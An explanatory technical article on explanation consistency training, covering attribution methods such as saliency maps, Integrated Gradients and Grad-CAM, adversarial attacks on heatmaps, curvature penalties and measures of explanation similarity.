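# Training neural networks to give consistent explanations, and what it does for robustness and interpretability

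## Feature attributions and why small input changes alter them

Explanation consistency training teaches a neural network to keep the explanations of its outputs much the same when its input changes slightly. An explanation here is a feature attribution, a list of scores for how much each part of the input mattered to the output. For a photograph, the scores form a heatmap over the pixels. A doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led a network to classify it as malignant. The method was developed because a change to the scan too small for anyone to see can substantially alter the heatmap without changing the classification.

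### Class scores and input gradients

Most of the research concerns classifiers, networks that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Attribution methods mostly work on the logit. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses it for visualisations because lowering the logits of the other classes is enough to raise a class's probability.

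Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are on the training examples. A regulariser is an extra term in that loss that penalises something other than error, such as large weights. Between two networks that fit the data equally well, training therefore favours the one with the smaller penalty. The explanation consistency loss is a regulariser that penalises changes in attribution.

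The basic ingredient of most attributions is the input gradient, the derivative of a class score with respect to each input value. Take a classifier with three input features and the score

S(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₃.

At the input (1, 2, 4) the score is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. The input gradient is (3, −2, 0.5), so a small increase in x₁ raises the score by three times as much, and a small increase in x₂ lowers it. The gradient is the same at every input because this score is linear. In a deep network the gradient varies with the input, so Simonyan and colleagues approximated the network near one particular image with a linear function whose weights are the gradient at that image. A single backward pass computes all of these weights.

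### The main attribution methods

A saliency map shows the size of the input gradient at each pixel, |∂S/∂xᵢ|. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature, xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. In the example above this gives (3, −4, 2), which adds up to the score of 1. It ranks x₂ as the most important feature, whereas the plain gradient ranks x₁ first. Both rankings are valid, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change in a feature, while gradient times input divides the input's actual score among its features.

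Both fail where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable case: a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although x is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input x′ (a black image, for instance) and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to x:

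IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the one-variable case, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 for half of the line and 0 for the other half. The average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. Integrated Gradients scores always sum to the change in output, S(x) − S(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

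Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on a late layer of an image network instead of on the pixels. The layer's feature maps Aᵏ are coarse grids, each recording where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each map to get a weight αₖ, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero, giving max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ). The heatmap is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks the paper describes, but it differs clearly between classes, while pixel-level maps often do not.

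Attention weights, which a model computes while making its prediction, can be read as feature attributions, but whether they show which words are important is disputed. A text classifier with attention computes a vector for each word, scores each vector against a query, and uses softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output layer then receives the weighted average of the vectors. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with gradients in recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. The rank correlation, on a scale where 1 means identical order, averaged about 0.37 on film reviews and around 0.1 on newsgroup posts. It was much higher, mostly 0.65 or more, in simpler networks without recurrence. Jain and Wallace could also often substitute very different weights and get virtually the same prediction. *A General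 Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a reply, "Attention is not not Explanation", which found that the substitute weights perform less reliably than the learned ones.

These methods can disagree even about the same input to the same network. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline. A claim that training has made explanations more stable is therefore a claim about a particular attribution method.

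### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Researchers discovered that small input changes could alter a network's predictions before they discovered the same about explanations. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made a network misclassify an image by adding a hardly perceptible change, chosen to maximise the network's error. The same change often caused a second network, trained on different data, to misclassify the image too. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

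Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave a simple explanation of why adversarial examples exist in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n input values, and the weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who can change each value by at most ε can raise the score by εmn by shifting every value in the direction of its weight's sign. For an image with 150,000 values and weights of average magnitude 0.01, changing each value by 0.007 raises the score by 10.5, even though nobody would notice any single change. Random noise changes the score far less because its effects mostly cancel.

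The standard defence is adversarial training: attack the network during training, and train it on the attacked inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work uses,

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label, L for the loss and δ for the attacker's change. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used a one-step version on handwritten digits, where it cut the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

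Adversarial training has since made networks more robust, but it usually lowers their accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models are 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. The most robust model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% under a strong standard attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examines four robust classifiers that keep 42% to 62% accuracy under attack on the larger ImageNet photographs. The study generated images on which these classifiers confidently disagreed with one another. People largely agreed among themselves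 about the images, but each classifier matched their judgements on its own disputed images only about half the time, which is chance level for a choice between two classes. Protecting a label against small changes of a specified kind therefore does not ensure that a network classifies images as people do.

### Attacks that change the explanation and keep the label

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) applies the same technique to the heatmap. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes the attribution at x + δ as different as possible from the attribution at x, without changing any pixel by more than ε or changing the predicted label. The search takes 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the difference, and keeps the most altered heatmap whose image still has the original label. One version of the attack reduces the importance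 of the pixels that ranked highest at the start. Another moves the heatmap's centre of mass as far as possible, and a targeted version moves importance to a region the attacker chooses. In one example, the network still correctly classifies a picture as a trailer truck, but the heatmap shifts to a cloud above the truck.

The untargeted attacks used 512 ImageNet images that SqueezeNet, a small pre-trained network, classified correctly. In the control condition, randomly moving every pixel up or down by 8 (out of 255) left, on average, less than 30% overlap between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after. Deliberate attacks changed the attributions considerably more. Of the three attribution methods in the main experiment, Integrated Gradients was the hardest to attack, but attacks still altered its results. The overlap figure can overstate the visible change, because random noise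 reshuffled pixels locally without much altering the heatmap's overall shape, and a person might have noticed little difference.

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can control the whole heatmap. The attack searches for an image whose heatmap matches any chosen target, while a second term in the search keeps all the network's outputs nearly constant. It worked for six attribution methods. In the paper's opening illustration, the heatmap becomes a line of text saying that the explanation was manipulated. New attacks on explanations continue to appear, such as *eXIAA* (2025).

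### Why curvature makes this possible

A linear score is immune to attacks on its gradient, because the gradient is the same everywhere. Some bending is necessary, and a slight change to the three-feature example is enough to show how it works. Let

S(x) = max(4x₁, 4x₂) + x₃.

At (1.00, 0.99, 0.50) the score is 4.50 and the gradient is (4, 0, 1), so x₂ appears not to matter. Lowering x₁ by 0.02 only reduces the score to 4.46, but it changes the gradient to (0, 4, 1), which moves all of x₁'s credit to x₂. ReLU networks, a common type whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, compute functions made of many flat pieces that meet at creases like the one between these two points.

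Curvature is how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, measures it, and for a small change δ the gradient shifts by roughly Hδ. Where H is large, a small δ can produce a large shift. Dombrowski and colleagues use geometry to explain how the gradient can change while the output stays the same. All the inputs that share one score form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is always at right angles to it. Moving along the surface leaves the score unchanged, but the more sharply the surface bends, the faster the gradient changes direction. For smooth networks, they proved that the direction of the gradient can change by no more than the surface's greatest curvature multiplied by the distance travelled along it.

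The number of inputs also matters. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that in a simple one-layer model, the relative change in importance scores can grow with the number of inputs because many tiny changes add up, as they do in adversarial examples. In that model, the input change that most disturbs the explanation also disturbs the prediction. In deeper networks, the direction that most disturbs the explanation differs from the one that most disturbs the prediction, and the two can even be perpendicular, so an attacker can alter either the explanation or the prediction without altering the other.

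Ghorbani and colleagues stress that a saliency map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at one exact input, both before and after the attack. The map changes because that sensitivity changes, so any fault lies in the network, not in the map.

### Robustness, stability and faithfulness

Writers often confuse three properties of networks and their explanations. Prediction robustness means that the predicted label stays the same under small input changes, including ones chosen by an attacker. Explanation stability means that the attribution stays similar under such changes. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) states this as a condition on the attribution g, requiring that ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x′ − x‖ for every x′ within a small distance of x. A smaller λ means a more stable explanation. Faithfulness means that the attribution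 reflects what the output actually depends on. A common test, described in *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), is to remove the features with the highest scores and see whether the network's performance drops sharply.

A model can have stable explanations, faithful explanations or robust predictions without having the other two. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Because its score is linear, the gradient describes the score faithfully and is the same for every image, so the explanation is perfectly stable. Yet a small attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In the trailer truck example, the label stays the same while the explanation changes. A method that returned the same heatmap for every photograph would be perfectly stable but would explain nothing. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and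 Interpretable Models* (2026) raises the more realistic concern that a very stable map may still point to a misleading region.

A faithful attribution may also look wrong to people. Sundararajan and colleagues show that, for a picture of a cabbage butterfly, Integrated Gradients also gives weight to the leaf underneath. Surroundings can contribute to a prediction, and if the network used the leaf, a faithful heatmap has to include it.

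Stability and faithfulness can conflict when the network is fixed. If its gradient changes sharply between two neighbouring images, a heatmap that stays the same must misdescribe the gradient for at least one of them. Changing the network removes the conflict, and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes a growing body of work that treats the quality of explanations as partly a product of training. Explanation consistency training is part of that work. An early example is *Semi-supervised Image Classification with Grad-CAM Consistency* (2021), which adapted an earlier scheme based on saliency maps to use Grad-CAM instead. The hope is that a network trained to keep its attributions steady will have gentler curvature. A single penalty in the training loss would then make the network's explanations more stable, make its labels harder to change, and make a heatmap for one image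 a more accurate description of the network's behaviour on nearby images.

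## The explanation consistency loss and how it is trained

*Explanation Consistency Training* (Han, Tu and Li, 2021) gave the method its name and general form. The goal was to learn from unlabelled data, which is often plentiful where labels are expensive. Training can require that a small change to a photograph not change the network's explanation, and checking this doesn't take a label, whereas checking whether the prediction is right does.

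### The objective

Training looks for the weights θ that minimise

(1/L) Σ ℓ(h(xₗ; θ), yₗ) + λ · (1/U) Σ ‖I(xᵤ; θ) − I(A(xᵤ); θ)‖².

The left-hand sum is the ordinary supervised loss ℓ, averaged over L labelled examples, where h is the network. The right-hand sum is the explanation consistency loss, averaged over U unlabelled examples. I is the explainer, which can be any differentiable attribution method, and A is the perturbation that produces the altered copy. The penalty for one example is the sum of squared differences between the two lists of attribution scores. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the supervised loss.

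Replacing I with h gives an output consistency loss, ‖h(x) − h(A(x))‖², which many semi-supervised methods already used. The two losses can differ greatly for the same pair of inputs. In the previous section's example, S(x) = max(4x₁, 4x₂) + x₃ with x₂ at 0.99, lowering x₁ from 1.00 to 0.98 gives a squared difference of 0.0016 between the scores and 32 between the gradients, which are (4, 0, 1) and (0, 4, 1).

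The explanation term would be useless alone, because a network that gave every image the same score would have a zero gradient everywhere and therefore a penalty of zero. Only the supervised term rules this out. A linear score also has a penalty of zero, however steep it is. The penalty therefore favours networks whose scores are close to linear around each example, without requiring them to be insensitive to their input.

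Han and colleagues built two versions, ECT-SM for images and ECT-ATT for text. ECT-SM uses the saliency map as the explainer. ECT-ATT uses the attention weights a(x), so its penalty is ‖a(x) − a(A(x))‖², where A replaces some of the highest-attention words with other words from the same text. The forward pass already computes the attention weights, so ECT-ATT avoids most of the computational problems described below. The rest of this section is about ECT-SM and related methods.

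### One training step with saliency maps

In ECT-SM the explanation is I(x) = ∇ₓhᶜ(x), the input gradient of the score for the highest-scoring class, c. The gradient keeps its signs, although a displayed saliency map usually shows only magnitudes. Penalising changes in the plain gradient is sensible because other methods are built from it. Integrated Gradients, for example, averages gradients at many points, so penalising its changes directly would take many times more computation. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, recommend stabilising the plain gradient for this reason.

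A score with two inputs and two weights is enough to follow a whole step. Let

S(x) = ½(a·x₁² + b·x₂²), with a = 4 and b = 1,

and take the input x = (0.5, 1) and the step size ε = 0.1.

1. A forward pass computes the score, which is 1.
2. A backward pass to the input computes the gradient, (a·x₁, b·x₂) = (2, 1).
3. The perturbation subtracts a multiple of that gradient, A(x) = x − ε∇h(x), which gives the copy (0.3, 0.9). Moving against the gradient lowers the predicted class's score as fast as possible, here to 0.585. This step is nearly free, because the gradient is already available from step 2.
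4. Another forward and backward pass, at the copy, gives the gradient (1.2, 0.9).
5. The penalty is (2 − 1.2)² + (1 − 0.9)² = 0.65.
6. The training program differentiates the penalty with respect to the weights. With the copy held fixed, the penalty equals 0.04a² + 0.01b², so its derivatives are 0.32 for a and 0.02 for b. The program multiplies them by λ, adds the derivatives of the supervised loss, and updates the weights as usual.

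The values a and b are the score's curvatures along the two axes. The penalty pushes a down sixteen times as hard as b, so it acts mostly on the direction in which the score curves most.

Han and colleagues used ε = 2.0 and λ = 20 with a small convolutional network. They chose λ based on the size of the losses, with little tuning.

The length of the step depends on the gradient, so a network with smaller gradients gets a smaller perturbation. Halving all of a network's scores would leave every label and the pattern of every heatmap unchanged, but it would halve the gradient, the step and the curvature. For a quadratic score like the one above, the penalty would fall to a sixteenth. Training can therefore reduce the loss partly by shrinking the scores. The supervised term counteracts this, because smaller scores mean less confident probabilities on the labelled examples.

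Han and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They expand the penalty as

‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖² − 2⟨g₁, g₂⟩,

where g₁ and g₂ are the two gradients and the last term is twice their inner product, and they conclude that it keeps gradients small. The expansion does not show this by itself. For a steep linear score the last term cancels the others exactly, and the penalty is zero. In their experiments, though, the saliency maps of the ECT networks did have much smaller norms, which fits the shrinking described above. Some of the apparent gain in stability may then be a change of scale, and distances that ignore scale, which the next section covers, can separate the two.

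### Why the penalty measures curvature

As the previous section noted, a small change δ shifts the gradient of a smooth score by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, so the penalty is about ‖Hδ‖². Now let A add independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² to every input value. Writing E for the average over the noise,

E‖Hδ‖² = E[δᵀHᵀHδ] = σ² · trace(HᵀH) = σ²‖H‖²_F.

The noise values at different positions are independent and have mean zero, so every product δᵢδⱼ with i ≠ j averages to zero, while each δᵢ² averages to σ². That leaves σ² times the trace. The last expression, the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squares of all the entries of H. Penalizing gradient differences under random noise therefore penalizes all the second derivatives together, without computing them.

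The two-weight score has the Hessian H = diag(4, 1). A step of 0.1 along the first axis changes the gradient by 0.4, giving a loss of 0.4² = 0.16. The same step along the second axis changes it by 0.1, giving a loss of 0.1² = 0.01. With noise of σ = 0.1, the expected loss is 0.01 × (16 + 1) = 0.17. This is slightly more than the loss from the worst single step of 0.1, because noise in two coordinates makes the step longer, typically about 0.14. A step of exactly 0.1 in a random direction gives an average loss of 0.085.

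Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, derived the same identity while working on prediction robustness. They used the gradient of the training loss instead of the gradient of a class score, and wrote the penalty as

(1/h²) · E‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where z is standard Gaussian noise and h is the step size. Dividing by h² keeps the strength of the penalty roughly constant when h changes. The ECT objective has no such factor, so anyone who changes its step size has to reset λ as well.

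An attacker looks for the direction that changes the gradient most. Wang and colleagues show that, to first order, the gradient can change by at most the radius of the allowed perturbation times the largest absolute eigenvalue of H. For H = diag(4, 1) and a radius of 0.1, that limit is 0.4. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of H's principal directions, and the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squares of all the eigenvalues, so a small Frobenius norm guarantees a small worst case. But when a network has one very large eigenvalue and thousands of negligible ones, the average change over random directions is a poor guide to what an attacker could do.

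### The cost of second derivatives

Computing H in full is impractical for an image network. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) adds ‖H‖²_F to the training loss. According to the paper, computing the exact second derivative would take one backward pass for every input value, and a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 of them. The paper instead estimates the norm by drawing a random vector v and differentiating the single number vᵀ∇S(x), which takes one backward pass. The consistency loss also avoids computing H, since it needs only the gradients at two points and their difference.

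Even so, step 6 takes more computation and memory than an ordinary training step. In ordinary training, the program runs the network forward, computes a loss from the output, and runs backward once to get the derivatives for the weights. In ECT-SM, the loss depends on input gradients, which themselves come from a backward pass. To compute how the weights affect those gradients, the program must record that backward pass and differentiate through it. Han and colleagues call this second-order optimisation. Each unlabelled example requires two forward passes, two backward passes to the input, and a final backward pass through all four, with the intermediate results held in memory throughout.

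ECT-SM saves a little computation by using its first gradient both as an explanation and as the direction of the perturbation. *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability* (2020) describes a related method with a similar saving, which computes the gradient at x once and reuses it in each later difference. The overhead is still large enough that researchers have looked for alternatives. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) report that training with explicit gradient and curvature penalties takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training.

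### ReLU networks

The derivation above assumes a smooth score, which most image classifiers in this literature lack. A ReLU network's score is linear within each of many regions of the input space. Each unit stays either on or off throughout a region, so the score's gradient is a fixed product of weight matrices, with the switched-off units removed, and its Hessian is zero. If x and its copy lie in the same region, their saliency maps are identical and the penalty is zero, so the example does not train the network to give stable explanations.

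The score max(4x₁, 4x₂) + x₃ has two such regions, which meet where x₁ = x₂. From x = (1.00, 0.99, 0.50), lowering x₁ by 0.005 stays inside the region, and the penalty is 0. Lowering it by 0.02 crosses the boundary, and the penalty is 32. Since the penalty is always one of these two values, the expected penalty under random noise is 32 times the chance of crossing. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 on each input, that chance is about 24% and the expected penalty is about 7.7. If the standard deviation is 0.001, the chance is less than one in a billion, so the noise used in training would almost certainly never cross the boundary, although an attacker could cross it with a change of 0.02.

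So the step has to be large enough to cross into other regions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the finite step in their own penalty measures how the gradient varies across a neighbourhood, whereas the exact Hessian of the logits would be zero. *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability* also argues for larger steps, citing earlier evidence that very local curvature information gave networks less robustness. But a large step compares only two points, so a gradient that changes between them and then changes back adds nothing to the penalty.

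When the points do fall in different regions, the training signal pulls the slopes of those regions towards each other, in the example (4, 0, 1) and (0, 4, 1). If both became (2, 2, 1), the crease would vanish, and x₁ and x₂ would share the credit wherever the input lay. Moving the crease further away could protect an example just as well, but the penalty does not directly train the network to do this, because units switch on and off in jumps, which have no useful derivative.

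Cosentino, Balestriero and Aazhang (2020), in *Deep Autoencoders*, analyse a closely related penalty. For ReLU networks, it compares the slopes of neighbouring regions. They describe cases in which it has no effect on the overall curvature, for instance when neighbouring regions differ only in a few units with small weights. They also counted regions in several autoencoders and found far more regions than data points in every neighbourhood they sampled, so most regions contain no training example. A penalty applied at the training examples can reduce the changes in slope near them, but smoothness elsewhere depends on the network's general regularity. Unlabelled data help by supplying more points at which to apply the penalty.

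Another remedy is to explain a different quantity. The logarithm of a class probability has the gradient

∇z_c − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ,

where the z are the logits and the p are the probabilities. The probabilities vary smoothly with the input, so this gradient varies even inside a single linear region. Mehrpanah and colleagues use log-probabilities to keep their attributions consistent with the theory of training they build on. As a consequence, second derivatives are not zero even in ReLU networks, which spares them the usual workaround of swapping ReLU for a smoother activation function. The explanation then answers a slightly different question, namely what favours this class over the others, and the added curvature comes from the softmax. The creases in the logits are still there.

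### Choosing the perturbation

The perturbation A determines which kinds of instability the training can detect. Random noise treats all directions alike, so it gives an unbiased estimate of total curvature but is inefficient at finding the directions where curvature is highest. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. If the score had a curvature of 4 in one direction and none in any other, a step of 0.1 in that direction would give a penalty of 0.16, but a step of 0.1 in a random direction would give only 0.00005 on average. Real networks are similar, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the eigenvalues for ordinary image classifiers and found only a few large ones.

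They also found a way to locate the large curvatures with little computation. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average alignment between the gradient of the loss and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43, on a scale where 1 means the same line. For two random directions it would be about 0.02. Because the penalty squares the change, that curvature adds several hundred times as much to the penalty for a step along the gradient as for a random step of equal length. This supports the adversarial choice in ECT-SM, which also steps along a gradient, although ECT-SM uses the gradient of a class score and the measurement used the loss.

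The alignment holds only on average, however. In the two-weight score, the gradient at the input (0, 1) is also (0, 1), so the ECT-SM step goes along the second axis. The resulting consistency loss is 0.01, which doesn't reflect the curvature of 4 along the first axis. Random noise with σ = 0.1 would give an expected loss of 0.17 at the same input. ECT-SM perturbs inputs in a direction chosen to disturb the prediction, but Ghorbani and colleagues found that a quite different direction may work better for attacking the explanation.

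A more thorough alternative is to search, at every training step, for the perturbation that changes the attribution most. This works like adversarial training and needs several rounds of second derivatives per example. Wang and colleagues point out that a gradient-based search cannot start on a ReLU network, because the logit's second derivative with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere. Attackers avoid this problem by computing their steps on a smoothed version of the network, and a defender would have to do the same or replace the ReLU activations.

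Geometric changes, such as flips, rotations and changes of scale, need a different comparison. If a photograph of a dog is flipped left to right, the heatmap should flip too, but a plain difference would penalise the network when its heatmap moved with the dog. Han and colleagues therefore apply the same transformation T to the original image's explanation before comparing, so the penalty is ‖T(I(x)) − I(T(x))‖². This is exactly right for flips and quarter turns, because they only rearrange pixels. For example, if the score S is the same for every image and its flipped copy, the chain rule gives ∇S(Tx) = T∇S(x), and the penalty is zero.

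Changing an image's scale changes the size of its gradients. If an enlargement turns each pixel into a block of four and the score stays the same, the gradients of the four new pixels must add up to the gradient of the old one, so each is about a quarter as large. A comparison that only lines up positions would then record a large difference even though the explanation has not really changed. Geometric changes are also too large for the Hessian approximation. For these changes, the penalty tests whether the explanation follows the object, which is a different property from low curvature.

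### Contractive autoencoders

The squared difference of derivatives is about ten years older than explanation consistency training, and it began as a way to learn features. An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a list of numbers, called the code, and then reconstructs the input from the code. It needs no labels. Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues, in *The Manifold Tangent Classifier*, trained autoencoders to minimise

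reconstruction error + λ‖J(x)‖² + γ · E‖J(x) − J(x + ε)‖²,

where ε is now Gaussian noise and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every code value with respect to every input value. This is the higher-order contractive autoencoder, which Rifai and others had introduced in 2011. With J as the explainer and added noise as the perturbation, the last term is the explanation consistency loss.

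Rifai and colleagues had a different purpose and were not studying heatmaps. The term ‖J(x)‖² makes the code insensitive to small changes in the input, but only very close to each training example. Penalising changes in J extends that insensitivity further out. The reconstruction error limits this insensitivity because the code must still distinguish one training example from another, so the code responds mainly to the directions in which real examples vary. Rifai and colleagues then used those directions to train a classifier.

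They wrote the term as a difference to avoid computing second derivatives, as later authors did, but their networks were easier to work with than deep ReLU classifiers for two reasons. Each layer of the encoder used the logistic sigmoid, a smooth function, so it had no kinks that second derivatives would miss. Each layer's Jacobian also had a simple formula that ordinary backpropagation can differentiate directly: row j is hⱼ(1 − hⱼ)Wⱼ, where hⱼ is the code value and Wⱼ its row of weights.

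In the technical report *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*, some of the same researchers (Rifai, Glorot and colleagues, 2011) penalise the size of the Jacobian at a noisy copy of the input, ‖J(x + ε)‖², without subtracting the Jacobian at the original input. Expanding this for small noise gives the ordinary penalty ‖J(x)‖², a term proportional to σ²‖H‖²_F, and a remainder that involves third derivatives. This penalty therefore also discourages curvature, but always together with the size of the gradient, whereas the difference penalty does not penalise a linear function, however steep.

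Their experiments measured only accuracy. On handwritten digits, a plain network with a smooth activation function had a test error of 1.82%. Input noise alone reduced it to 1.33%, the Jacobian penalty alone to 1.31%, and the two together to 1.19%. Networks with rectifier units (ReLU) benefited less from the noise than from the penalty alone, which the report describes as surprising. This would make sense if noise helps mainly by exposing curvature, since rectifier units have none except where their slope changes, but the report does not test that explanation.

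### A cheaper curvature penalty

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* appeared a year before explanation consistency training and had the stability of explanations as its goal. Wang and colleagues penalise curvature at the training example itself, without a perturbed copy. Their method, Smooth Surface Regularization, starts from the worst-case bound above, which depends on the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. To get a Hessian that is not zero in a ReLU network, they take second derivatives of the training loss, for which an earlier result gives a formula:

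H̃ = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ.

The columns of W are the input gradients of the logits, and p is the vector of class probabilities. For CIFAR-10, the matrix built from W and p is 3,072 by 3,072. Its nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of a 10 by 10 matrix with one row and column per class, so the largest is quick to find. The training loss includes an added term proportional to that eigenvalue.

With two classes the formula simplifies to a single nonzero eigenvalue,

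p(1 − p)‖w₁ − w₂‖²,

where w₁ and w₂ are the gradients of the two logits. This shows what the method does and does not penalise. It penalises a large gap between the logits' gradients, most of all when the network is undecided: at p = 0.5 the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25, and at p = 0.99 it is 0.0099. The creases between linear regions do not appear in it, because the formula uses the slopes of one region only. Any effect on the creases has to come indirectly, from making the slopes smaller overall. The consistency loss has the opposite profile, since on logits it responds to creases and to nothing else.

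Wang and colleagues compared their method on 500 CIFAR-10 images with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and with IG-NORM, which searches during training for the perturbation that most changes Integrated Gradients and penalises the change. They attacked the saliency maps with changes of up to 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255 per pixel, and summarised the results as an area under the curve across those budgets. The table gives this area for cosine distance, which compares the direction of two attributions and ignores their scale. Lower values mean the attributions are more stable. The top-k attack is designed to lower the ranking of the most important pixels, and the manipulate attack, from Dombrowski and colleagues, is designed to produce a chosen heatmap.

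| Training | Change under top-k attack | Change under manipulate attack | Accuracy | Hours per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.72 | not given | not given |
| Smooth Surface Regularization | 0.45 | 0.41 | 81.2% | 0.18 |
| Adversarial training | 0.55 | 0.47 | 82.9% | 0.24 |
| IG-NORM | 0.12 | 0.03 | 49.5% | 0.44 |

The curvature penalty cut the change by more than a third and took less time per epoch than either of the other two methods. Cosine distance ignores scale, so smaller gradients alone cannot explain the improvement. Stabilizing the plain gradient also helped Integrated Gradients, which is built on it, and the area under the top-k attack fell from 0.60 to 0.35.

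IG-NORM produced by far the most stable maps, but its network was wrong about half the time, so the stability figures mean little without the accuracy figures. It was also sensitive to its starting weights, and the figures are for the best of several attempts. A better-tuned version might have lost less accuracy, so the comparison is not a fair test of searching for the worst perturbation.

The ranking of the other two methods depends on the measure. One measure is the share of importance that stayed on the original top 20 pixels, where higher is better and the maximum is 3. Under the manipulate attack, adversarial training scored 1.04 on this measure and the curvature penalty scored 0.80. Under the top-k attack, adversarial training scored 0.43, worse than ordinary training at 0.51, while the curvature penalty scored 0.68.

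## How to measure whether two explanations are similar

In the comparison above, adversarial training kept explanations more stable than the curvature penalty did by one measure and less stable by another. The choice of measure matters even more in explanation consistency training, because the same formula often serves as both the training loss and the test. If the formula is flawed, the network can learn to lower the loss without making its explanations more similar, and it will still score well on a test that uses the same formula.

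### The common measures

Suppose a network's attribution to four features is (5, 4, 1, 0). The table compares it with four altered versions.

| Altered attribution | Squared distance | Cosine similarity | Top-2 overlap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 2, 0.5, 0): every score halves | 10.5 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.0 |
| (4, 5, 1, 0): the top two features swap | 2 | 0.98 | 100% | 0.8 |
| (5, 4, 0, 1): the bottom two features swap | 2 | 0.98 | 100% | 0.8 |
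| (5, 2, 3, 0): the third feature overtakes the second | 8 | 0.90 | 50% | 0.8 |

The halved attribution is the most different of the four under squared distance, the measure in the explanation consistency loss. Its heatmap would still look identical to the original's, because software normally rescales the scores before displaying them.

Cosine similarity is the inner product of the two attributions divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the attributions point in the same direction.

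Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features in one explanation that are also in the top k of the other. It suits people who look only at the brightest part of a heatmap, but it ignores the order within the top k and everything below it. It also depends on k relative to the number of features n, since two unrelated explanations overlap by k/n on average. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) uses a stricter version called sign agreement, which counts a feature only if its score also has the same sign in both explanations. Overlap changes in jumps, so it has no useful derivative and cannot be used directly as a training loss.

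Rank correlation compares how two explanations rank all the features. The table gives Spearman's version, which is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. Kendall's version is the share of feature pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it, which gives 0.67 for each of the three swaps. Both versions count a swap at the bottom of the list as much as one at the top, so in a photograph with thousands of nearly irrelevant pixels, the order of those pixels can dominate the result.

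The local Lipschitz ratio takes the size of the input change into account. It is the largest value of

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

over all inputs x′ near x, where g is the attribution. A related score, max-sensitivity, leaves out the division and, as Sarpong and Commey define it, takes the largest change within a given radius. Nobody can check every nearby input, so researchers usually estimate both from random samples. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses 50 samples per image and *FRInGe* (2026) uses ten. The largest change in a sample can only underestimate the largest possible change. Both papers first rescale every attribution to length 1, so that differences in overall scale do not count.

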